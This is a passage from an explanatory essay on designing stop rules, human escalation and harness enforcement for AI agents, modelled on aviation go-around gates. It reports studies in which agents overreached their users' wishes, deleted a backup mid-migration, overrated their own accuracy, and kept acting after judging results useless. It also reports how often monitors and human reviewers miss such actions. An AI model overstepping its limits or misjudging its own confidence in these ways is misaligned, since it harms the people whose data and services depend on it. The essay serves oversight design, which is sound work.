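Checking also costs money. Liang and colleagues also tried larger models as monitors. On one set of 425 runs, Claude Opus 5 was better than any other monitor in the study at telling failures from successes, but its checks cost $127 and raised the cost per solved task by 34.7%. The small monitor's checks cost 44 cents on the same runs, but it stopped none of them.

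### Can agents estimate their remaining budget?

The switch gate requires enough steps and money to finish, so somebody has to estimate how much the rest of the task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make this estimate themselves. They recorded complete runs, replayed each one turn by turn, and asked the same model to either give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, searching for answers, fixing software and managing a warehouse.

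All five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, on all four tasks. On software tasks, their estimated ranges contained the true figure 6.5% to 44.3% of the time. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Stopping a run as soon as the model first called it impossible nevertheless saved a good deal.

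| Model | False-abort rate | Failing runs stopped | Tokens saved on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.6% | 124 of 215 | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.2% | 62 of 169 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 101 of 183 | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 123 of 221 | 55.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.9% | 140 of 306 | 38.8% |

These savings are compatible with late recognition, because a single early "impossible" ends the run even if the model would have answered differently at the next turn. The rates aren't comparable with FailFast's, since Lin and colleagues count the share of individual estimates that were wrong. A run contains many estimates, so the share of good runs stopped could be higher. Lin and colleagues put the loss in overall success at 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They also replayed finished runs instead of letting agents estimate as they worked, and newer models may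 estimate better.

An agent's report that a task is impossible is therefore worth acting on, at least where a mistaken abort does little harm, but its estimate that ten steps will be enough deserves much less trust. For the database task, the company can rehearse the switch and the final checks, count the steps, and reserve slightly more than the longest rehearsal took. If the longest took eight steps, a reserve of ten is reasonable.

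### How NASA and the FAA arrived at 300 feet

Many pilots think their airlines' stability gates at 500 or 1,000 feet are unrealistic. Researchers from the FAA and NASA used flight simulators to find out how late a crew can still correct an unstable approach.

*Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, describes a 2017 experiment in which 36 airline pilots flew more than 3,000 approaches in simulators of three airliners. Each approach began at 100, 300 or 500 feet with the aircraft in some combination of too fast, too high, off to one side or descending too quickly. The pilots had to land even when they would normally have gone around, so the researchers could measure how well crews recovered without the result depending on who chose to go around. The researchers also made the landings harder than usual by simulating a heavy aircraft,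 a tailwind and a wet runway.

Pilots touched down about equally well from 300 and 500 feet, but significantly worse from 100 feet. The comparison between 300 and 500 feet wasn't quite fair, because the aircraft started closer to the correct path at 300 feet than in the worst cases at 500. A second experiment, with 24 pilots, used the same deviations at both heights and varied the wind and visibility. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues combined the results in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft* and again found little difference between 300 and 500 feet.

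They propose the same three heights as the procedure Smith describes. Crews may correct a deviation at 1,000 and 500 feet, but at 300 feet they must go around unless all of these hold:

- The speed is between the target and 10 knots above it.
- The aircraft is less than one dot (a mark on the instrument) from the correct path, both vertically and sideways.
- No terrain warning is sounding.
- The engines are running above idle.

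The same numbers apply in all weather, though the evidence for that is mixed. The paper reports that wind affected touchdown more than any other variable in the second experiment, but concludes that wind and visibility had little effect compared with the state of the approach.

Campbell, Zaal and colleagues then tested an earlier version of the criteria, without the engine condition, on the same 24 pilots, as reported in *Pilot Evaluation of Proposed Go-Around Criteria for Transport Category Aircraft*. The simulator pushed many of the aircraft off course or off speed below 500 feet, early enough for the crew to recover by 300. Of 768 approaches, 416 ended in a go-around, and more than half of those go-arounds began above 300 feet. Crews landed 84 times when the aircraft was outside the limits at 300 feet. By the paper's counts, they went around in about 56% of the cases where the final gate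 required it. That is far above the usual 3%, but the crews had just been briefed on the criteria and had no passengers or schedule to consider.

Most of the pilots who broke the limit seem not to have known. Pilots said they had met the criteria in 73 of the 90 answers they gave after landings outside the limits. Many of these aircraft were only a knot or two too fast. The 84 landings outside the limits were no worse than the others, so by that measure the gate would have caused 84 false aborts. Ten of the 24 pilots still found the criteria unacceptable, most often because they thought 300 feet was too low.

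### Warning gates and final gates

The gates at 1,000 and 500 feet are warnings. They can be strict because a false alarm only requires the crew to make a correction. The 300-foot gate is final, and the researchers placed it above the height at which recovery starts to fail.

A designer can find an agent's equivalent of a decision height by giving the agent a copy of the work with a known fault, such as dates in the wrong format, and varying how many steps it has left. If the agent usually repairs the fault with 20 steps left but rarely with 10, the last check for that kind of fault should come at least 20 steps before the deadline.

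By this reasoning, the database task's trial gate is too strict. It ends the run if any trial record fails to match, but with a threshold of 0.05, only a nearly hopeless run should stop there. It would work better as a warning gate that lets the agent correct the conversion and repeat the trial up to twice, but the switch gate has to stay final.

Agents may not respond to warnings as well as pilots do. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a critic, a small model that predicts failure, to interrupt agents mid-task. Each interruption either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic was accurate, scoring 0.94 where chance is 0.5. Yet on a set of research questions, the interruptions cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best, because they disrupted runs that had been going well.

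If interruptions turn a share *r* of failing runs into successes and a share *d* of successful runs into failures, they help only when the failure rate is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a 50-task pilot on simulated household chores, Vasudev and colleagues estimated *r* at 12% and *d* at 56%, which gives a break-even failure rate of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so they predicted a benefit, and the full test showed a small improvement of 2.8 percentage points. Few agents in real use fail that often. A designer should run a similar pilot before adding warning gates, though the estimate of *d* will rest on a handful of cases if so few runs succeed. A specific message, such as "212 dates do not match", may disrupt an agent less than a general prediction of failure, but Vasudev and colleagues didn't test that.

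### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

All these limits could, in principle, change automatically during a run. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes such a rule for models working through a problem. The model stops as soon as its expected future reward falls below the value of a fallback, such as declining to answer. This amounts to recalculating the threshold decision at every step, and the rule is optimal under idealised conditions.

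A fixed limit will sometimes be wrong, as the eight-step limit would be for an agent that needs nine steps to sort out the dates. An adaptive rule could let that run continue if it had a good estimate of the run's chance of success. But agents overestimate their chances, even in runs that are about to fail, so a rule that relied on their estimates would tend to give extra time to the runs least likely to succeed.

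A fixed number is also easier to audit. Anyone with the log can count eight steps and see whether the harness stopped when it should have. To audit an adaptive rule, they would have to reconstruct what the monitor estimated at the time and decide whether the estimate was reasonable. A fixed number is also harder to dispute during a run, when an agent can always report that it is nearly finished and a tired person watching may want to agree.

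A limit can depend on the circumstances and still be fixed before the run. Flight crews calculate a new V1 for each takeoff, but they don't recalculate it while accelerating. The company could likewise set the step limit at 20 plus one for every 1,000 records, which gives 60 for this task and 100 for one twice the size. A live estimate is still useful if it can end a run early but not extend it.

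The company should review its numbers when it changes the model, the tools or the kind of task, or when the harm a failure would do changes, as it might before a busy shopping season. It should also review them if error rates drift from what it planned for. Detecting that drift takes some effort, because no one can see whether a stopped run would have succeeded. The company can let some rehearsals on a duplicate database continue past the limit and record when the harness would have stopped them.

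A limit designed to stop 5% of good runs should produce about one false abort in every 20 good runs, so a single false abort is not a reason to change it. Three or more in 20 would happen by chance about 8% of the time, and four or more less than 2% of the time, so four would be a good reason to review the limit.

Any change to the limit should take effect between runs, when nobody has a half-finished copy they want to save. If the limit stops a run that seemed one step from success, the company can start another and count the case at the next review.

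## Planning what follows a stop, including the call to a human

Suppose the switch gate in the database task fails at two in the morning. The old database is still serving customers, the new one holds a copy that may be faulty, and somebody expects the move to be finished by breakfast. If the rule only stops the agent, that person has to work out what to do next without a plan.

A pilot who abandons a landing has much less to improvise. The chart shows the missed approach, and the crew review it before they descend. When the forecast for the destination is poor, a flight under instrument rules must normally also carry enough fuel to reach another airport. Blajev and Curtis recommend that crews agree before the descent which kinds of instability will make them go around, and update that briefing in a quiet period just before the approach.

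### What makes a go-around dangerous

Go-arounds can still go badly wrong. For the part of the Flight Safety Foundation project on how crews fly them, reviewers examined 64 go-arounds from published accident and incident reports between 2000 and 2012. They rated 18 high risk, 25 moderate risk and 21 free of risk. The sample wasn't random, so it can't show how often go-arounds go wrong, but it gives some idea of what the dangerous ones had in common.

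Crews decided late to go around in 39% of the 18 high-risk events and 8% of the moderate-risk ones, and they faced a complex situation at the time of the decision in 50% and 8%, respectively. High-risk go-arounds were also more likely to surprise the crew and to begin below the minimum altitude, while crews had more often foreseen the possibility of a harmless one. The numbers are small (39% is seven events), and a late decision may be a sign of a flight already in trouble. The danger came from the pilots' handling in 34 of the 43 risky events, and pilots failed to start the go-around properly twice as often as they strayed from the correct path later.

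Most pilots get little practice at go-arounds. Data from almost 500,000 flights showed one go-around per 340 approaches, and a long-haul pilot may fly one every two or three years. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that practising go-arounds only when fully prepared and only from the missed approach point doesn't reflect the situations in which the decision is hardest.

In their summary, Blajev and Curtis write that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, as reported by crews. In their detailed findings, the figure is one in ten go-around *reports*, which would overstate the danger if crews mostly report the eventful ones. The flight data allow only a partial check because they cover one of several possible hazards. Crews exceeded the speed limit for extended flaps in 2.4% of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4% in twin-aisle jets.

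An agent's awkward stops happen between gates, in the middle of a write or halfway through the switch. The company should rehearse those too, by stopping runs at such points on a duplicate database and checking each time that a customer could still place an order.

### From the stop to a safe state

The agent's equivalent of a missed approach has five steps:

1. Start no new actions, and deal with any already under way.
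2. Bring the task to a safe state.
3. Undo the partial work, or deliberately keep it.
4. Record which rule fired and why.
5. Notify a named person.

Cancelling a run may not stop the tool calls it has started. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several frameworks. In OpenAI's SDK, cancelling interrupts an asynchronous tool the next time it pauses to wait, but doesn't stop a synchronous tool at all. In LangGraph, a tool call may already have started when the run's worker stops. Customer records could therefore keep arriving in the new database after the run has ended, even after a clean-up script has emptied it. The harness has to wait for such calls to finish, or kill them, before it cleans up.

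*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns 30 design decisions into requirements that a builder can test. One requirement is that no new tool call or model request may begin after a stop. Joshi's own harness failed at least part of this requirement, so it's worth testing even when the builder has thought about it.

In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the process down in sequence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses this example to argue that a "kill switch" is a poor model for stopping AI systems. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state" but does not define one. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

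The designer therefore has to define the safe state for each task. In the database task, it could be that exactly one database is accepting customers' changes and holds all the changes so far. This is already true before the switch. If the run stops during the switch but before the commit point, the harness has to reconnect the old database. After the commit point, reaching a safe state means finishing the switch.

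**Undoing or keeping the work.** *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that returns the agent to a checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each outside effect since then. A framework's own rollback usually does less. LangGraph's, for example, restores only the state of the agent's program. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. It also notes that effects outside the agent often cannot be literally undone.

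A half-finished migration can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the agent did to the original database. Suppose the run stops after 31,000 of the 40,000 records. If the agent has only read from the old database, the company has lost some money and a night. If it deleted each batch after copying it, to save space, then 31,000 customers are in one database and 9,000 in the other, and neither can run the service. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent drops the backup before the transfer is complete and cannot recover when the migration fails. Each such deletion is a small, unplanned commit point. The simplest protection is to forbid the agent to delete any original or backup during the run, and leave that job to a person a week or so later.

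Whether to keep the partial copy is harder to decide. It may help someone find the fault, but it also duplicates customers' personal data and gets more out of date by the hour. A reasonable compromise is to keep the log and the records that failed, and delete the rest.

Joshi requires exactly one recorded reason for every ending, and warns that a harness may store an error as "completed", which makes a failure look like a success in the history. A useful entry for the switch gate would be "02:10, 39,988 of 40,000 records match, switch blocked". The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a handoff that lists the current status, the next action, the obstacles and the rules in force. The person taking over has to accept the handoff, and a message to a shared inbox can't ensure that anyone does.

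All this takes steps and money. The ten-step reserve in the database task allows eight steps for a successful switch and its checks, but a failed switch can take longer. If the new database refuses the connection on the seventh step and the agent needs five more to restore the old one, it will run out of steps while the service is down. With a script that restores the old connection in one call, the agent would still have two steps for the record and the message. At 50 cents a step, the harness must also reserve $5, so ordinary work has to end at step 50 or $25, whichever comes first.

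### Which stops need a person

If the agent lacks a permission at the tool gate, the run can simply end and leave a message for the morning. A person needs to be on call only when there is something to decide before the situation gets worse, or when the agent lacks the authority to go on. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a compact rule for this. The agent should escalate if any of these holds:

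- its chance of success is below a threshold, τ
- the action is irreversible
- the cost is above the amount it may spend on its own

The table applies this rule to the database task, with τ at the switch gate's 0.885 and a spending limit of $25.

| Situation | Why the rule calls a person | Is the call useful? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial copy has a 40% chance of leading to success | 0.40 is below 0.885 | No, because continuing does little harm at this point |
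| The agent wants to delete a failed trial copy | Deletion is irreversible | No, because the originals are safe |
| Copying is nearly done and spending passes $25 | Over the limit | Yes, if the person can approve more money |
| All records match and the agent wants to switch | The switch is hard to undo | Yes |
| The connection fails just after the commit point | The chance of success has dropped | Only if the agent keeps working while it calls |

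The rule picks out the switch, the most important case, even when the agent is confident. It needs three changes to fit the rest of the task. Each gate should have its own threshold, the list of irreversible actions should leave out those that destroy nothing of value, and after the commit point the agent should notify someone without waiting for a reply.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive where to set the threshold. If asking costs *r* and acting on a mistake costs *w*, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

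1 − *r*/*w*

In the invented units used for the switch gate, switching to a bad copy loses 900 + 5 − 20 = 885 more than aborting. If a review uses 10 units, the agent should ask for one unless it is at least 98.9% sure the copy is good. Switching becomes better than aborting at a much lower confidence, 88.5%.

Models apply very different thresholds for asking for help when they set their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, with a statistic on how accurate their predictions were likely to be. GPT-5-mini asked for help about half the time when accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of model-condition combinations. Newer models may do better, but a designer can avoid the issue by measuring the chance of success and having the harness apply the threshold.

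### How carefully people review

The formula assumes that the person always gives the right answer. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people who approve agents' actions one at a time miss most of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe actions, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check by a model blocked 89% of the same commands.

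Anthropic was arguing for that automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The check also does worse on some real cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Both articles still recommend careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, which would include the database switch.

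A poor reviewer makes asking much less valuable. With a perfect reviewer at a cost of 10, asking is the best choice at the switch gate whenever the chance of success is between about 9% and 99%. If the reviewer instead approves every good copy but catches only 13.6% of bad ones, asking is best only between about 88% and 92%. Below that range the agent should abort, and above it the agent should switch without asking. The 13.6% figure comes from testers who were looking at shell commands rather than database comparisons, so the exact range means little. Still, a company that adds an approval step without checking how well people review may gain almost nothing.

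Users who write their own permission rules still approve actions that go too far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents carried out 148 such actions under user-written policies, and users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver, so designers shouldn't treat it as a sign of trust and widen the agent's permissions.

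Some users may instead supervise by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This kind of supervision would work poorly for a database switch at two in the morning, because nobody would be watching.

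Claude classified only 0.8% of the agents' actions in Anthropic's data as appearing irreversible. At that rate, a little under 40% of runs with 60 actions would contain at least one. Asking a person only about irreversible actions would cause few interruptions, so the reviewer might have enough attention left to read each request.

### Setting a budget for questions

A designer can also limit how often the agent asks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such interruption budgets on eight models in simulated customer service, where the agents asked 2.84 questions per session without a limit. Each question used one unit of the budget, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have done without it. For example, an agent can avoid asking customers to confirm their only order, but it has to ask whether they will accept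 a replacement.

With a limit of one to three questions, the estimated effort required of customers fell by 36 to 73%, and the agents kept 86 to 94% of their task reward. Having the agent check each question against a record of earlier answers cut the effort by another 13%, with little further loss of reward. A language model played the customers, so these results don't measure fatigue in real people. However, when human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with the effort measure 75% of the time about which conversation took more effort.

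Losing 6 to 14% of the reward may be acceptable in customer service but not in a database move. When an agent in the study ran out of questions, it had to carry on without an answer. If the database agent has already asked two questions and needs a third answer, it should stop rather than guess how to shorten customers' names. The approval before the switch shouldn't count towards the question budget. Zhang and colleagues likewise exempted confirmations that a company's policy requires.

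### What to show, and how long to wait

Many approval prompts omit information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents working with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved everything automatically in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever the script contains.

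The evidence may not be in the action at all, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A reviewer of the switch therefore needs to see:

- what will change for customers, and when
- the result of the comparison, with any records that differ
- how to go back, and until what point that is possible
- what happens if the reviewer refuses or doesn't answer

*Think Before You Act* (2026) would also include the agent's reasoning in the call to a human. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input to its automatic check so that they can't lead to a bad decision. A person could be persuaded in the same way, so the harness's measurements should come first and the agent's argument last, if it appears at all.

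*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives an approval request a deadline, a package of evidence that nobody can alter afterwards, and a safe default that applies if the deadline passes. For the database task, the deadline depends on when the switch stops being safe to start. Suppose the quiet period ends at 5:00, the switch and its checks take 20 minutes, and restoring the old database would take another 10. Approval must then arrive by 4:30. If the agent asks at 2:10 and nobody answers, the harness can call a second person at 3:10 and give up at 4:30, keeping the old database in service. As after any long pause, the approval should count only if a fresh comparison also passes.

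The safe default changes during the task. Claude Code's auto mode calls the user after the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, and if there is no user to ask, it ends the process. Ending the process is sensible for most coding work, but partway through the switch, the default has to be restoring the old connection or, after the commit point, finishing the switch.

### When someone may override a gate

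The Civil Aviation Authority's 2026 notice on unstable approaches accepts that continuing is sometimes safer than stopping. A captain may continue to a landing, but should do so only because of a specific, identifiable hazard that makes going around the greater risk on that occasion. Examples include a fault in an aircraft system, a performance limit, or another aircraft in an unusual position. Low confidence in flying a go-around doesn't count, nor does unease about the manoeuvre, schedule pressure, or a feeling that go-arounds are abnormal. Busy airspace shouldn't normally count on its own, because controllers' procedures already allow for go-arounds.

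A captain has to apply this test in seconds, but someone overriding an agent's gate usually has time to fill in a form, such as this one for the switch gate.

| Question | Example of an acceptable answer |
|---|---|
| Which condition failed, and by how much? | 12 of 40,000 records don't match |
| What specific harm will stopping cause this time? | The old database's disk will be full at about 3:30, and it will then reject every order |
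| What shows this, apart from the agent's own report? | At 2:10 the disk monitor showed 96%, rising by 1% every 20 minutes |
| Why is continuing less harmful? | 12 customers will have no account until morning, instead of all 40,000 being unable to order |
| What else could remove the hazard? | Nobody can add disk space before 6:00 |
| What does the override cover? | This gate, in this run, until 3:30, for these 12 records only |
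| Who approves it? | The named owner of the customer service, who has seen the list of 12 |

The agent may fill in the first answer, but it must not approve the form. If any answer is missing, the gate stands.

Some reasons for continuing should never be enough. "The run is nearly finished" and "we have already spent $22" describe the past, and neither changes what would happen to customers if the run stopped. "We promised to finish tonight" is the equivalent of schedule pressure. If missing the date would cause serious harm, the company knew that beforehand and should have accounted for it when it set the gate. "Nobody has tested the restore script" is like a pilot's low confidence in flying a go-around. It may be true and alarming, but it was a reason not to start the run.

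A real hazard increases the loss from aborting in the threshold formula. If that loss rises from 20 to 400, the required chance of success at the switch gate falls from 0.885 to 0.505. The evidence for the increase goes under the second question on the form. Without a new hazard, the loss is still 20 and the threshold stays at 0.885.

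## Enforcing the rule from outside the agent

The stall rule in the database task ends a run that has stopped making progress. A designer can write the rule in the agent's prompt, show the agent a running count of steps without progress and let it decide whether to stop, or have the harness count the steps and end the run. A running count is like an automatic cockpit alert, which leaves the decision to the crew.

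### An experiment with a failing search tool

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared all three using agents that answer questions with a search tool. Each question required facts from two paragraphs in a ten-paragraph knowledge base. The agent could take up to eight actions, each a search, a keyword lookup or its final answer.

The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs about other questions. They used six patterns: the tool failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, failed from the third result on, or never failed. An agent does badly if it gives up at the first bad result and the tool then recovers, or if it never gives up on a tool that doesn't recover.

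They recorded the agent's judgment of each result separately from its next action. After each result, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it couldn't influence what the agent did next.

To test whether agents act on these judgments, the researchers compared histories at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. They held the step fixed because an agent that always answers at its sixth action would answer more often after five useless results than after one, even if it ignored the results. An agent that stops based only on the step number would answer equally often in both groups, while one that stops because useless results have accumulated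 would answer more often in the first.

### Prompt, running count or harness

Wherever the researchers recorded judgments, agents correctly called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

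Perhaps the agents expected more searching to help. To check, the researchers asked three of the models, again in discarded copies, how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

The table shows the effect of changing the prompt or the harness. The first figure in each cell is how much more often, in percentage points, the agent answered after an unbroken run of useless results than after a mixed history at the same step. The second is the share of questions it got right, averaged over the six patterns.

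| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −11; 19.2% | −2; 26.3% | −6; 44.8% | −7; 50.9% |
| Budget stated in the prompt | −18; 32.8% | −10; 31.2% | −20; 46.4% | 0; 58.1% |
| "Answer after five useless results" in the prompt | −31; 20.6% | +9; 26.7% | −18; 43.9% | +8; 52.6% |
| Running count shown | −24; 36.0% | −14; 26.6% | −15; 42.6% | not tested |
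| Harness forces an answer after five | +33; 23.7% | +37; 32.8% | +33; 47.4% | +33; 57.2% |

A negative figure isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent that has found something useful has more information to use in an answer. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each additional useless judgment separately. Each one lowered the three smaller models' probability of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points without a rule, but raised it by 15 to 17 points with the harness rule.

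Only the harness made stopping follow the evidence for every model. This is partly by design, since the harness forces an answer after five "useless" judgments. The improvement in success is better evidence that the rule helps. It ranged from 2.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to 9.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a control, the harness acted on random "useless" signals and did worse, so the timing of the stops mattered.

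Success rates alone aren't strong evidence for using the harness, though. Stating the budget worked about as well as the harness rule for three models and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best when the prompt gave a price for each search, beating the harness rule by 5.3 points on the same questions.

When the researchers doubled the budget from eight actions to sixteen, the three smaller models still typically waited until their last action to answer. This roughly doubled their calls to a failing tool without improving success. Under the harness rule, the typical stopping point didn't change. If agents in the database task behaved like the smaller models, a company that raised the budget from $30 to $60 might pay for twice as much wasted work.

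It makes sense to both state the budget and have the harness enforce the rule. The combination was never worse than either method alone by more than a preset margin of five points. The researchers did not test a running count together with a stated limit of five, so those two might work better together than either did alone.

Most of the models tested were small, and stronger ones may need less help. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the harness would have stopped it. The rule raised its success rate from 40% to 51% when a tool failed permanently, but the average gain across all six patterns was 2.2 points, which could be chance.

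The failures were also artificial. When Zhang and colleagues instead used paragraphs on the right topic, agents recognised them as useless less often (84 to 97% of the time). After five such judgments in a row, they still answered only 2 to 23% of the time.

The harness rule needed three to five extra model calls per question to collect the judgments. For three of the four open models, a simple program that searched the agent's reasoning for phrases replaced those calls with almost no loss of success. Another program, which only checked whether a result shared enough words with the question, did about as well as the agent's judgment. In the database task, the harness can count matching records directly, so the stall rule doesn't need the agent's judgment.

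### When instructions do help

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) got better results from prompts in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They gave 12 models 144 risky tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates the tools. The requests were harmless but left out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a house without saying which Alice Smith.

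One prompt told agents they could quit. Another told them they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A separate model scored the results from 0 to 3.

| | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.007 |
| Instructions on when to quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

An increase of 0.40 is 13% of the whole scale. Writing the five-result rule in the prompt changed the four open models' success by between −0.9 and +1.7 percentage points and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 4.3 points. The two studies measure different things, so these figures don't show which effect is larger.

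The findings are compatible because the agents faced different decisions. An agent can decide whether a request is too vague by reading it, but to follow the five-result rule it has to keep track of its judgments over several steps and act on the total.

In the quitting study, explicit instructions raised safety scores by an average of 0.64 for the six proprietary models, but only about 0.15 for the six open ones. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under those instructions, and its safety score fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their conditions on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

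The quitting study also didn't test whether agents quit in the right cases. All 144 tasks were risky, so even an agent that quit at random would probably have become safer. The small loss of helpfulness suggests, though only indirectly, that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. In the search experiment, permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often too early. On 55% of questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real results.

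A designer should therefore use the prompt for stopping rules that depend on doubts only the agent can notice, and the harness for rules that depend on anything it can count. For the database task, the designer might use the prompt to instruct the agent to stop if two customer records seem to belong to the same person. The harness should count the steps without progress.

### Three ways to check a call before it runs

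Several research systems enforce rules on an agent's tool calls. The simplest is *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. For example, the trigger might be a bank transfer, the condition that the recipient isn't a family member, and the action to ask the user. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a prepared step, or make the model reconsider.

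*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. For example, a shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before it reads their order. When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C translates the rules and the log into logic. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true, then checks whether the run could still obey the rules after that call. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. Kamath and colleagues prove that a run that has obeyed the rules so far will still obey them after any call Agent-C allows.

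*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) starts earlier, with the agent's plan. The model writes its plan in a restricted language so that a program can check every path through it. The program verifies that each call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that it follows the policy. If the plan fails these checks, the model gets an explanation and can try again. The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call during the run and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then look at the plan for another way forward.

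Checking the plan also helps ensure that required later actions happen, which a gate on individual calls can't guarantee. If the agent must read back every file it writes, Soteria can reject a plan that leaves out that step.

| System | What it guarantees | Measured or expected cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The action follows whenever the trigger occurs and the condition is true | About 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a condition | Simulated household robot: hazardous tasks fell to 0%, and safe ones from 58.6% to 54.3% |
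| Agent-C | No call it allows breaks a rule | More model output for every rejected call | Customer service: Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 71.8% to 75.2%, and GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6% |
| Soteria | No call breaks a rule, if the tools behave as described | Claude Opus 4.6: from $0.32 to $0.80 per airline task, but from $0.97 to $0.43 per longer computer task | Claude Opus 4.6: from 52% to 88% on airline tasks, and from 11.6% to 18.6% on longer computer tasks |

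The rows aren't directly comparable. Agent-C and Soteria count a task as completed only if the agent broke no rules, so some of their improvement comes from preventing violations that would have disqualified a finished task. On the longer computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% without enforcement, but broke rules in more than half of those. With Soteria it finished 18.6%, so a company that didn't care much about the broken rules would have got less work done by using it.

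After blocking a call, AgentSpec's robot rules could end the task, whereas Agent-C and Soteria give the agent another chance. In a test of Soteria's components, Gemini 3 Flash completed 38% of airline tasks without violations when Soteria checked only its plans in advance, and 62% when a monitor also checked calls as they happened.

Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is less certain than it looks in the table. He et al. repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller replanning allowance. Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be chance. AgentSpec allowed some violations in these tests and in Agent-C's, but the competing teams had translated the policies into AgentSpec's format themselves, and some of the failures may come from the translation.

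### Withholding tools and splitting budgets

A harness can also hide a tool until the agent is allowed to use it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that works this way. The developer divides the task into stages and lists the tools available in each. In the database task, the agent wouldn't see the switch tool until it had passed the switch gate.

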